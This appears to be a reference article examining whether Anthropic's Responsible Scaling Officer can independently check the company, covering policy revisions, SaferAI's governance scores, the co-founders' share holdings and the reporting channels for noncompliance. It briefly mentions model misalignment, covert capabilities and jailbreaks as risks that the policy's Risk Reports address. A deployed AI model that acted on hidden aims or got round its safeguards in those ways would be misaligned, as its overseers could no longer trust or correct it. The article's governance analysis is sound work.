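# Outside assessments of the independence of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

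## What the Responsible Scaling Officer does and who has held the post

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, employs a Responsible Scaling Officer to carry out its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments for managing catastrophic risks from those models. The officer and the chief executive together approve the decisions that the policy governs. Anthropic has named two people to the post, both co-founders who held another senior executive job at the same time. Outsiders have asked whether someone in that position can check the company.

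### The policy and why it has an officer

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of AI capability and the precautions each would require, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. Applying such commitments requires someone to judge whether the tests were thorough enough, how close a model is to the next level, and what ambiguous clauses mean. Version 1.0 also included a procedural commitment to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. A year later, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said the purpose of the post and the company's other internal governance measures was to implement the policy effectively "across the company".

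Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026, and a ninth, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Several of the revisions were minor, but the February 2026 rewrite was substantial. Until then Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without safeguards that kept risk below acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It also introduced the Risk Report, an assessment of its models' risks published every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite partly as a way to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable.

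The rewrite changed what the officer has to judge. Anthropic had come to think that a fixed list of controls for future models was "overly rigid" and preferred to ask how strong an argument a developer could make for safety. Whether a company has installed a listed control is mostly a matter of fact, but competent people disagree about whether an argument is strong enough, so the outcome now depends more on who decides.

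### The officer's duties in each version

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* established the post, and version 2.0 expanded the officer's duties, according to the policy's changelog. Version 2.0 lists seven duties, while version 3.4 (2026) lists six, in the same words as version 3.0. Both lists are open-ended, since the duties "include (but are not limited to)" those named.

| Matter | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
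|---|---|---|
| Changes to the policy | Proposes updates to the board | Proposes updates, jointly with the chief executive, for the board to approve after consulting the Trust |
| Decisions about models | Approves training or deployment decisions, on the basis of capability and safeguard assessments | Approves development or deployment decisions, on the basis of risk assessments |
| Contracts | Reviews major contracts, defined as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy | Reviews major contracts, with deployment partnerships as one example |
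| Implementation | Oversees it, including whether it has enough resources | Unchanged |
| Noncompliance reports (staff reports that Anthropic may have broken the policy) | Receives and addresses them | Unchanged |
| Warning the board | Promptly notifies the board of noncompliance that poses material risk | No longer on the officer's list; the company as a whole undertakes to do it |
| Interpretation | Makes judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies | Unchanged |

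The general description of the job also became narrower. In 2024 Anthropic made the officer responsible for "reducing catastrophic risk", primarily by seeing that the policy was well designed and well implemented. Since February 2026 the officer has been responsible for implementing the policy, and the description no longer mentions reducing catastrophic risk.

Two of the powers that version 2.0 gave the officer outside the numbered list let the officer slow development without the chief executive's agreement. At the time, Anthropic ran a full assessment of a model only after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements such as fine-tuning. The officer could order a full assessment earlier. If a model came out only just below a danger threshold, the officer could also limit further training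 to less than the usual fourfold step until stronger safeguards were ready. The 2026 rewrite abandoned the system of thresholds behind both powers, and version 3.4 has no direct counterpart to either.

It does give the officer one new power to act alone. If the officer judges that the public version of a Risk Report leaves out information an outside safety researcher would need, the report counts as "significantly redacted". The chief executive, the board and the Trust can each make the same finding. An external review then becomes compulsory, but only if the report also covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. In an external review, an outside body that has seen the full or nearly full text publishes commentary on it.

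### How a Risk Report gets approved

The August 2026 report, for example, was 186 pages long, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It covered "Model 2", an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were already using heavily. Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents involving its models.

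Under version 3.4, Anthropic's own subject-matter experts first assess the risks and write the draft, much of which is argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. The chapter's argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The chapter also contains Claude's review of the assessment.

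Colleagues then comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. Anthropic will "usually" ask trusted outsiders to comment as well. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would review the draft. By version 3.4, it instead promised to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which no longer requires the reviewers to be separate from the people who wrote the draft.

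The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" of whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any development or deployment plans that depend on it may go ahead. The drafters and commenters have no vote. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two executives, although requiring both to approve would in practice give each a veto.

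The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust become involved only after the decision, when the chief executive and the officer "promptly" send it to them with the report and the internal comments. In 2024, if the two executives decided to deploy a model, they had to share the decision with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". The 2026 procedure omits that phrase, so the executives must still inform both bodies quickly but no longer have to do so before acting.

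The one exception concerns marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. If this argument plays "a major role" in justifying a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The policy does not specify who decides whether the role is major. It could well be the officer, who makes the judgement calls on interpretation.

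Anthropic then publishes the report with redactions, and at least 200 employees receive the complete text. Outsiders may also comment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one chapter of the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review, though it made no redactions.

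Not every decision goes through these steps, because Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model, and the officer's general duty to approve deployment decisions applies. Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it can also hold back a model for its own reasons. On 30 November 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

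### The board and the Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The Trust exists to help keep that balance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the Trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". They are meant to bring expertise in fields such as AI safety, public policy and national security. The trustees hold a separate kind of share that pays them nothing but generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.

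The board is less detached from management. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on it, and his fellow co-founder Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. When he and the Responsible Scaling Officer report a decision they have made to the board, he is also one of the members receiving the report.

### Who has held the post

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief technology officer, was the Responsible Scaling Officer for the policy's first year and oversaw its initial implementation. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him on 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 took effect. McCandlish was to concentrate on his work as chief technology officer, and Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) did not cite any criticism of him as a reason for the change.

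In the same announcement, Anthropic reported its first review of its own compliance, which covered McCandlish's year. The company had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and in some tests it had not used standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

It also advertised a new job, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the many teams involved in the policy, including those that test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards, protect the company's systems and draft the policy itself. The officer kept the power to approve decisions.

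Version 3.4 does not name the officer. The best official evidence that Kaplan holds the post is still the October 2024 announcement, which is more than two years old.

### What independence means here

Much of the outside criticism uses terms from risk management, which are usually illustrated with a bank. Suppose a bank's lending team agrees to make a large loan to a property developer. The team is the "first line" because it makes the decision, brings in the revenue and is responsible for the risk that the developer will not repay. The credit-risk department is the "second line". It advises the lenders, questions their assumptions about property prices and can object to the loan, and it reports to a chief risk officer instead of the head of lending. Internal audit is separate from both lines. Months later, its auditors check a sample of loan files to see whether the lenders kept to their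 limits and whether the risk staff really challenged them, and report their findings to the board.

The arrangement guards against the person who wants a loan also being the one who certifies that it is safe. Anthropic's officer does not fit neatly into it, because the same person approves deployments, which looks like first-line work, and reviews contracts for consistency with the policy, which looks like second-line work. SaferAI, a French non-profit that grades AI companies on risk management, has scored Anthropic on this kind of separation.

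Separate duties are only part of what people mean by independence. A bank's risk officer may sit in a different department from the lenders and still own a great many of the bank's shares. An employee with no shares at all may still be grading their own decisions. And someone free of both problems may be careless or mistaken, with nobody placed to notice. For Anthropic's officer, that makes three questions:

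- Are the officer's duties separate from the decisions that the officer is supposed to check?
- Does the officer's personal stake in Anthropic's commercial success affect the officer's judgement? Both named holders are co-founders, and after the share sale a company owned by the co-founders is to have 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters.
- Who checks the officer? The policy provides, for instance, that at least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer's own conduct.

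## Whether the officer's duties are separate from the decisions being checked

Anthropic's officer approves model releases and also oversees whether the company follows its own rules for them. SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues could not tell whether this puts the officer in the first line, which makes decisions, or the second, which challenges them (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025, revised 2026). They still gave Anthropic the highest mark of any company for having an executive risk officer.

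### How SaferAI scored the policies

Stelling and colleagues compared the safety policies of twelve companies that had promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish one. They took 65 criteria from risk management in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation, weighted them, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion. A score of 50% meant that a policy still had important gaps, and 75% meant that it had only minor ones. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed the results.

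Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. On risk governance, which includes who makes decisions, who challenges them and who audits them, Anthropic scored 49% against a median of 20%. These scores are low for a leader, but the researchers chose a benchmark they called aspirational. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 51% overall and 75% on governance.

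SaferAI scored companies on their written policies, so a company that made good promises would score well even if it broke them, and a careful company would score badly if its policy said little. SaferAI also checked whether a policy included a process without judging whether the process was any good. A company could earn marks for promising an outside audit and then choose auditors with too little expertise or independence. It could also earn marks for having a risk officer who lacked independence.

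### The score for the officer

The criterion's title requires only that the company "has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources", but the fuller definition in the study's appendix is stricter. To stay independent, the officer should make sure that risk management runs properly but should "not be the risk owner", the person who answers for a particular risk.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75%, which means minor gaps on their scale. They explained the score in one sentence, noting that only Anthropic had such an officer and that they could not tell which line the officer sat in. They in effect treated the officer's independence as a minor matter, even though their definition depends on it. They also had little evidence on staffing. The passage they quoted makes the officer responsible for ensuring that the policy has enough resources, which is different from the officer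 having enough staff.

The 75% is therefore best understood as credit for creating the post at all. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero.

The same uncertainty affected a second score. Anthropic got 50% for having clearly defined risk owners. The researchers again cited the officer and complained that the policy did not specify whether the officer owned the risks or only advised on them. The two criteria conflict, since a company gets credit under one for naming a risk owner and under the other for having an officer who is not one. Anthropic got credit under both for the same post, based on the same list of duties.

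Stelling and colleagues also described the post in both ways when they discussed their results, and both descriptions fit the policy. They cited Anthropic's officer as the only real example of a dedicated risk executive in their discussion of independent oversight. But when they discussed discretion, they used the officer and the chief executive as an example of company leaders keeping the final say.

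Cohere, a Canadian AI company, scored only 25% on this criterion because it delegates authority over risk to its chief scientist. Jared Kaplan, the last person Anthropic named as its officer, is also Anthropic's chief science officer. But SaferAI scored only the policy, which describes the officer as "a designated member of staff", so Kaplan's other job probably had no effect on Anthropic's score.

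### The checks around the officer

The officer's role in making decisions would matter less if other people could effectively challenge those decisions. SaferAI scored several such checks, and Anthropic's results were uneven. The last column gives each criterion's share of a company's total score, calculated from the study's weights.

| Criterion | Anthropic | Highest score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
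| Executive risk officer | 75% | 75% (Anthropic) | 0.8% |
| Clear risk owners | 50% | 75% (Microsoft) | 1.6% |
| People who can challenge management | 25% | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) | 0.8% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 50% (Microsoft) | 2.5% |
| External audit | 75% | 90% (G42) | 2.5% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | 2.5% |
| Staff's freedom to speak up | 90% | 90% (Anthropic) | 0.8% |

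SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company, and disclosed this. Some figures in the study's text differ from those in its appendix table. The table gives Anthropic 35% overall and Microsoft 75% for internal audit. It shows eight companies with zero for a risk officer, because Microsoft scores 25%. None of these differences affects the assessment of Anthropic's officer.

Anthropic lost marks on challenge because it had no standing group whose job was to object. It promised to collect comments from staff and outside experts, but comments on some decisions would only be used to improve its future methods. On "high-stakes issues", the chief executive and the officer would "likely" ask for comments before deciding. Version 3.4 of the policy is firmer, since both executives now receive internal comments with every Risk Report before they approve it, but there is still no standing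 group.

OpenAI separates the people who advise from the people who decide, which Anthropic's policy does not do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who then decide. OpenAI scored 90% for this group but zero for a risk officer. It scored only 50% for challenge, partly because the leaders can also decide without the group. Anthropic's officer has more power than the group, because the officer's approval is required.

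OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can review management's decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. Anthropic's board approved changes to the policy and received reports on models, but Stelling and colleagues found no committee responsible for risk.

Anthropic scored 25% for internal audit because its policy planned independent checks of its security programme but mentioned no internal audit function. It scored 75% for external audit because it promised a review by an outside firm or expert about once a year. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the officer had received a report and approved it on time without assessing whether the approval was sensible.

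Anthropic got its best mark in the table for letting staff speak up, partly because it promised that employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer.

The appendix offers almost no advice on improving the officer's post. SaferAI's summary of Anthropic's weaknesses does name two missing parts of its governance, a central risk team and a risk committee of senior managers, and Anthropic scored zero for both. Either could provide a second opinion on the officer's decisions from inside the company, provided the officer did not run it.

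### How much the officer's score counts

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that also grades AI companies, published an earlier scoring sheet with the same criteria in July 2025. Risk governance made up 25% of the total, advice and challenge made up 20% of governance, and the risk officer made up 17% of advice and challenge. Multiplying the three gives the officer's share of the total:

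0.25 × 0.20 × 0.17 = 0.0085, or 0.85%

The later study kept these weights but gave the last one more precisely, as 16.7%, because six criteria share that category equally. This makes the officer's share of the total about 0.83%. Anthropic's mark of 75% therefore contributed roughly 0.6 of the 34 percentage points in its total. If Anthropic had proved that its officer was independent, and SaferAI had raised the mark to 100%, the total would have risen by another 0.2 points.

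Anthropic's lead in the ranking is thus almost no evidence about whether its officer is independent. Even within governance, the officer accounts for only about 2.5 of Anthropic's 49 points. Internal audit and a board risk committee each count three times as much as the officer, and Anthropic scored 25% on both.

Comparing the two sets of scores also shows how much they depend on the scorer's judgement. The officer's mark stayed at 75%, but Anthropic's mark for clear risk owners rose from 25% in the July sheet to 50% in the later study. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could score an ambiguous passage differently, and published the quotations behind each score so that readers could check the scoring.

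### Earlier and later ratings

SaferAI lowered Anthropic's rating in October 2024, when version 2.0 of the policy replaced version 1.0. Anthropic presented the new version as "a more flexible and nuanced approach" to risk. SaferAI tends to mark companies down for flexibility because it wants outsiders to be able to predict what a company will do and check whether it did.

In the later study, Stelling and colleagues criticized changes to Anthropic's policy since version 1.0, but none of their complaints was about the officer. They noted that the policy had lost a more detailed procedure for escalating problems, a numerical safety buffer and a mention of planning for a pause in scaling. They also noted that Anthropic had weakened its promised protection against insiders who might steal a model, one week before it released Claude Opus 4, a model that required that protection.

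The 2024 rating is hard to compare with the later scores. SaferAI originally counted everything a company had published, including research papers and reports on individual models, but later counted only the safety policies. This was partly because the old method favored companies that publish a great deal.

The study covers version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect in May 2025. Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026, after SaferAI finished its assessment, so the scores do not reflect the rewrite. SaferAI also left out a separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, because it considered the Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive.

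More recently, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic a C+ overall and a B for governance and accountability, both the best grades among the nine companies it covered. The index covers much more than written policies, but the B combines four indicators and provides little information about the officer in particular.

### Sorting the officer's current duties

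In version 3.4, Anthropic still does not place the officer in either line, but the six duties it lists can be sorted by kind of work.

| Duty | Where it fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approving development and deployment decisions | First line | This settles whether Anthropic takes the risk |
| Proposing changes to the policy | Second line | Risk staff usually draft the rules that decision-makers follow |
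| Reviewing major contracts | Second line | The officer compares other people's deals with the policy |
| Overseeing implementation, including resources | Mostly second line | The officer monitors other teams, although allocating resources is a management decision |
| Handling noncompliance reports | Second line or audit | The officer looks into possible breaches after they happen |
| Interpreting and applying the policy | Either | Compliance staff interpret rules for others, and decision-makers interpret them for themselves |

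Most of these duties are second-line work. The first is a problem because the officer helped make the decisions that most need checking.

Suppose the officer and the chief executive approve a Risk Report that partly relies on comparisons with other companies' models. The officer judges that the comparisons did not play "a major role", so the board and the Trust do not have to approve the report. An employee disagrees and reports a breach of the policy. The officer has now approved the report and interpreted the clause on board approval, and may also receive the complaint. Staff can choose another recipient, and a complaint about the officer's own conduct must reach a board member, but the officer would still be responsible for interpreting the disputed clause.

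The officer could still reasonably be placed in the second line. Some banks let their chief risk officer veto a large loan, and nobody considers the risk officer a lender because of it. If the chief executive is responsible for the decision to release a model and the officer can only block it, the officer is a second-line executive with unusually strong powers. The requirement that both approve a release fits this interpretation.

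The policy's wording fits a separation of first-line and second-line duties less well. The two executives jointly judge the risk assessment, a second-line task, and approve the plans that depend on it, a first-line task. The policy names no one else as the owner of the risk.

Anthropic could fix this on paper by naming another executive as the owner of each risk and describing the officer's approval as a veto, which would bring the officer much closer to SaferAI's definition. But the officer would still be chief science officer too, and presumably have a large say in what research the company does and which models it builds. A bank would not normally ask its head of lending to serve as chief risk officer as well.

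## Whether an executive with a commercial stake can judge the risks

An officer who can block a release must also be willing to do so, and Anthropic's officer may have a large financial reason not to. Jared Kaplan, the last person the company named to the post, owns about 1.4% of Anthropic. At the company's public offering price in November 2026, his stake was worth about $20 billion.

Critics who call this a conflict of interest rely on three claims:

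- The officer gains when Anthropic develops and deploys models.
- The policy leaves the decision to the officer's judgement.
- Nobody without the same interest has to agree first.

The public record supports the claim about money. A critic overstated the claim about judgement in 2024, but later revisions have made it more accurate. The claim about agreement is true of most decisions about models but false of changes to the policy, which the board must approve.

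### What the founders own and control

Kaplan's holding is public because Anthropic disclosed its co-founders' shares when it filed to sell stock in October. He had 242,351,170 shares at the end of September, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). Investors in the last private funding round paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share. Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 a share, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

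Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, so the last column shows the 20% that Kaplan would keep. Both value columns are calculated from his September share count.

| Price per share | Kaplan's whole stake | The fifth he would keep |
|---|---|---|
| $58.90 (private round, May to June 2026) | $14.3 billion | $2.9 billion |
| $83 (offering price, 18 November) | $20.1 billion | $4.0 billion |
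| $111.50 (opening price, 19 November) | $27.0 billion | $5.4 billion |

These values are slightly too high because the count includes about 2.2 million options that Kaplan would have to pay to exercise. They also don't subtract any shares he sold in the offering. The October filing named all seven co-founders as sellers but left the amounts blank.

A different officer's stake might not be public. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding, but he is outside the founders' group and does not appear in the ownership table, so outsiders cannot look up what he owns. The same could be true of an officer Anthropic chose from its ordinary staff.

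Also requiring the chief executive's approval does not address this problem, because Dario Amodei's holding was within 1% of Kaplan's. Sam McCandlish, the previous officer and now Anthropic's chief architect, had about 232 million shares.

The giving pledge reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. At the offering price, every 1% rise in the shares would still add about $40 million to the part Kaplan keeps. He would also have more to give away, which is an incentive if he cares about the causes he funds.

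A founder also loses if a model causes a disaster, so a large stake could in principle encourage caution. But the stake reflects only Anthropic's losses, not the harm to other people. Suppose a release would raise the company's value by 2% but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe that wiped the company out. Kaplan's shares would gain about $400 million, against an expected loss of about $20 million. On the value of his shares alone, the release would be an easy choice, though the people who would suffer in the catastrophe might disagree. He presumably cares about much more than his shares.

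Some of the decisions the officer judges are central to the business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Automated AI research is also one of the dangers the policy is supposed to manage.

The founders' voting power is separate from their financial stake. According to Anthropic's filing, the holding company that gives them 50.1% of the vote owns a single "Class F" share with no right to profits. Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that a founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and keep a say in how the Class F share is voted. If the founders cannot reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding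 company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The founders' voting control could make the officer more independent in one respect. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so a founder who blocks a profitable release has less to fear from them than an ordinary executive would. But this control also prevents shareholders from overruling the founders when they think the founders are taking too many risks. The Trust has some power over management because it elects most of the board, although Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

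Some recent evidence suggests that Anthropic does not always put commercial interests first. Dario Amodei announced the November pause in model releases eleven days after the shares began trading. It is too early to know how long the pause will last or what it will cost. The pause applies only to releases, so Anthropic can continue developing models.

### The 2024 dispute about personal judgement

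When version 2.0 of the policy came out, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, objected that too much now depended on two men.

The commenter had read version 1.0's promise to pause as an attempt to draw red lines, although the company could later decide that a test had been "overly conservative". The commenter argued that under version 2.0, employees would design the tests as they went along and send the evidence to the chief executive, so the outcome would depend on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". In the commenter's view, Amodei had a huge incentive to deploy because holding a model back might endanger the company.

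Another user replied that the commenter had misread both versions. Anthropic had not fully specified its tests in version 1.0 either, and had not promised to design them before training a model. Under version 2.0, staff first had to write a report arguing that the model was safely below the danger threshold. The two executives could only approve or reject that case, so Amodei had gained a veto over a conclusion the responsible team had already reached. The same user criticized another part of the new policy, which seemed to let Anthropic rely more or less indefinitely on "interim measures" if it could not implement the required safeguards.

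The commenter accepted both corrections and apologized for reading too quickly, but still thought Anthropic had weakened the policy. In version 1.0, a trigger could be a numerical threshold, such as a model passing at least 50% of a set of autonomy tests. In version 2.0, it was the result of an internal process that the policy barely described. The commenter suspected that Anthropic had been estimating the risk by rough judgment all along, but was disappointed to see the company make this official.

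The reply was right about the procedure but slightly overstated the protection it offered. A veto helps only if the executives want to stop something, and the worry was that they would approve a weak case. Version 2.0 let them make "the ultimate determination" about whether the case was good enough and "decide any deployment-related issues". Staff could in theory refuse to make a case they did not believe, but they would be refusing their own bosses.

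Anthropic moved even further from fixed triggers in version 3.0. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he was "concerned" about the change because danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

### Pressure on the risk assessments

The best evidence that commercial pressure affects Anthropic's assessments comes from inside the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities and that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky, who reported to the officer as an adviser, had worked mainly on the policy since joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the development of version 3.0. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions, but he said he had felt the pressure himself.

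Karnofsky blamed the old policy. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed the next threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, or for automating AI research, people generally understood the policy to require security that could withstand state-backed thieves. He saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it nearly to a halt. An honest finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company.

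Anthropic has accepted some burdensome precautions on uncertain evidence. In May 2025 it activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. Karnofsky acknowledged that, more than nine months later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This counts against the idea that executives with a stake will always choose the convenient answer. But Anthropic could adopt the protections and still release the model, which made the decision much easier than one that would have stopped development.

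Anthropic could reduce this pressure by limiting the consequences of an honest answer, or by choosing a judge with less at stake. Version 3.0 took the first approach. A Risk Report is supposed to describe the risk, whatever it is, and a bad finding does not automatically require a pause. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier, which seems plausible for the people writing the reports. But it also gives the two executives more freedom to go ahead after a bad finding, and their financial interest is unchanged. A report of high risk could also still drive away customers and, now that the company is listed, lower its share price.

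Anthropic has a stricter standard for outside reviewers. According to Karnofsky, it wants them to have no equity in the company and no other connection that could create a conflict of interest "in reality or perception". He said that part of their credibility would come from "their lack of the problematic incentives we have", and he saw a possible problem even with non-profits that might hope for donations from Anthropic's employees. The officer has to approve every Risk Report, but neither of the two people named to the role could serve as an external reviewer of one under this standard.

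His account does suggest a practical reason for giving the post to someone senior. To make its models resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, Anthropic needed help from many teams with other priorities. The officer was involved in decisions across the company and met regularly with people from different departments. A junior employee might have struggled to get those teams' attention. This is a reason to choose an officer with authority, but an executive can have authority without owning billions of dollars of shares.

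### Who had to agree to version 3.0

The officer also helps write the policy by proposing changes jointly with the chief executive. The board must approve the changes, which gives people outside management a formal say that they lack in most decisions about models. The trustees, who have no financial stake, are only consulted.

The February 2026 revision shows how the process can work. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that drafts close to the final version had been widely visible to staff for at least three months. Mowshowitz said he had confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently". The directors may have discussed the changes earlier, and a late vote does not prove that they failed to examine them. But by then Karnofsky, an adviser who reported to the officer, had spent a year pushing for the revision and working on it. He is also married to Daniela Amodei,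 who chairs the board.

The most controversial change was dropping the policy's strictest promise, which was to pause unilaterally if Anthropic could not make its models safe enough. Kaplan, who was responsible for carrying out the policy, defended the decision to TIME, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He thought unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that Anthropic was making a U-turn.

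Karnofsky defended the change at greater length, arguing that a company that paused alone would probably look alarmist, while its competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. Anthropic could also spend a long period unable to show that its models were safe or to convince anyone else that they were dangerous, and a pause during that time might achieve little. He preferred ambitious but achievable goals, which Anthropic now publishes in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. He thought a unilateral pause might still be right in some circumstances, but did not trust anyone to define them in advance.

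Karnofsky admitted that nothing in the policy's text ensures that the Risk Reports or the Roadmap will be good. He argued that policies like this work mostly because some people at the company take them seriously, and he did not think they should be designed to improve a company where nobody cares about safety. This is probably his deepest disagreement with the critics. People who worry about a conflict of interest want rules that still work when the person applying them is tempted to ignore them. Karnofsky thinks nobody yet understands AI risk well enough to write such rules without doing harm.

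Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, responded in April. He thought it was better for Anthropic to admit that it would not keep its promise than to break it quietly later. But because others had relied on the promise, he thought Anthropic should face consequences for breaking it. The previous version had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold first without equivalent protections. He objected that under the new version, Anthropic could be the first to cross one. He also feared that without the threat of having to stop, the company would invest too little in precautions. In his view, outsiders would have to decide whether they trusted its leaders.

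He said he would publicly admit that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. The pause announced in November could eventually meet that condition.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that the old commitments were unworkable but said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He argued that this impression had benefited them by making work at Anthropic more socially acceptable, and that many had since become very rich. His complaint was about employees in general, but it resembles the one about the officer in that people with a financial interest in Anthropic's growth had told outsiders that the policy would restrain the company.

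Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, had listed a severe or wilful violation of the policy among his red lines for the company. When another forum user asked why version 3.0 did not count, he replied that updating and violating a policy are "completely different actions". A violation would be, for example, knowingly putting misleading content in a Risk Report or retaliating against someone who reported noncompliance. He also thought the new version was better for safety, and said he objected to the old one because following it would have led to bad outcomes, not because it was costly. A critic answered that most people had understood the promise as "we won't do this", without an exception for Anthropic publicly changing its mind.

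Hatfield-Dodds is right that openly revising a rule is different from breaking it. Staff and the public at least learn what has changed, and the board has to approve the revision. But the distinction offers limited protection against a conflict of interest, because an officer who finds a rule too expensive can join the chief executive in asking the board to replace it.

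## Who checks the officer

An employee who thinks the officer has broken the policy needs to be able to tell someone other than the officer. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who rated AI companies' safety practices on a scorecard called AI Lab Watch, wanted every company to give staff a way to take concerns about risk policies to the board as well as to colleagues, anonymously if they preferred.

At first Stein-Perlman could find only a promise by Anthropic to set up a process for noncompliance reports. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic then told him that the company had recently formalised one, and that it met Stein-Perlman's criteria, including independence. Hatfield-Dodds also corrected him on how often Anthropic tested models after release. Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's overall score from 45 to 48 in response to the two corrections. He was relying on an employee's word about the process,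 since Anthropic had not published it. Hatfield-Dodds expected version 1.1 of the policy to describe it, but Anthropic never listed a version 1.1 and went straight to 2.0 that October.

The scorecard has no category for the officer. Its front page covers tests for dangerous abilities, preparation for models that scheme against their makers, safety research, misuse and security. The request for a reporting process is the closest Stein-Perlman came to rating the role. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so his scores predate the 2026 rewrite of the policy.

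### Reporting the officer

Suppose an employee suspects that the officer approved a model without the evidence the policy requires.

In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds explained on LessWrong how an Anthropic employee could report a problem. A two-page internal document linked to a reporting platform run by an outside company, where the employee could describe the problem, upload files and receive a random password for exchanging messages later without giving a name. The link also worked from a personal device, or after the employee had left Anthropic. By default, the report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Sam McCandlish. To avoid him, the employee had to send it to the board instead, where Daniela Amodei was responsible for such reports.

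Other users wanted a director who was not close to the chief executive. Daniela Amodei is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who approves the same decisions as the officer. Hatfield-Dodds thought she would handle a complaint about her brother properly, but he could see why someone might be uncomfortable making one to her. He said he would email a different director, and would suggest that Anthropic add that option.

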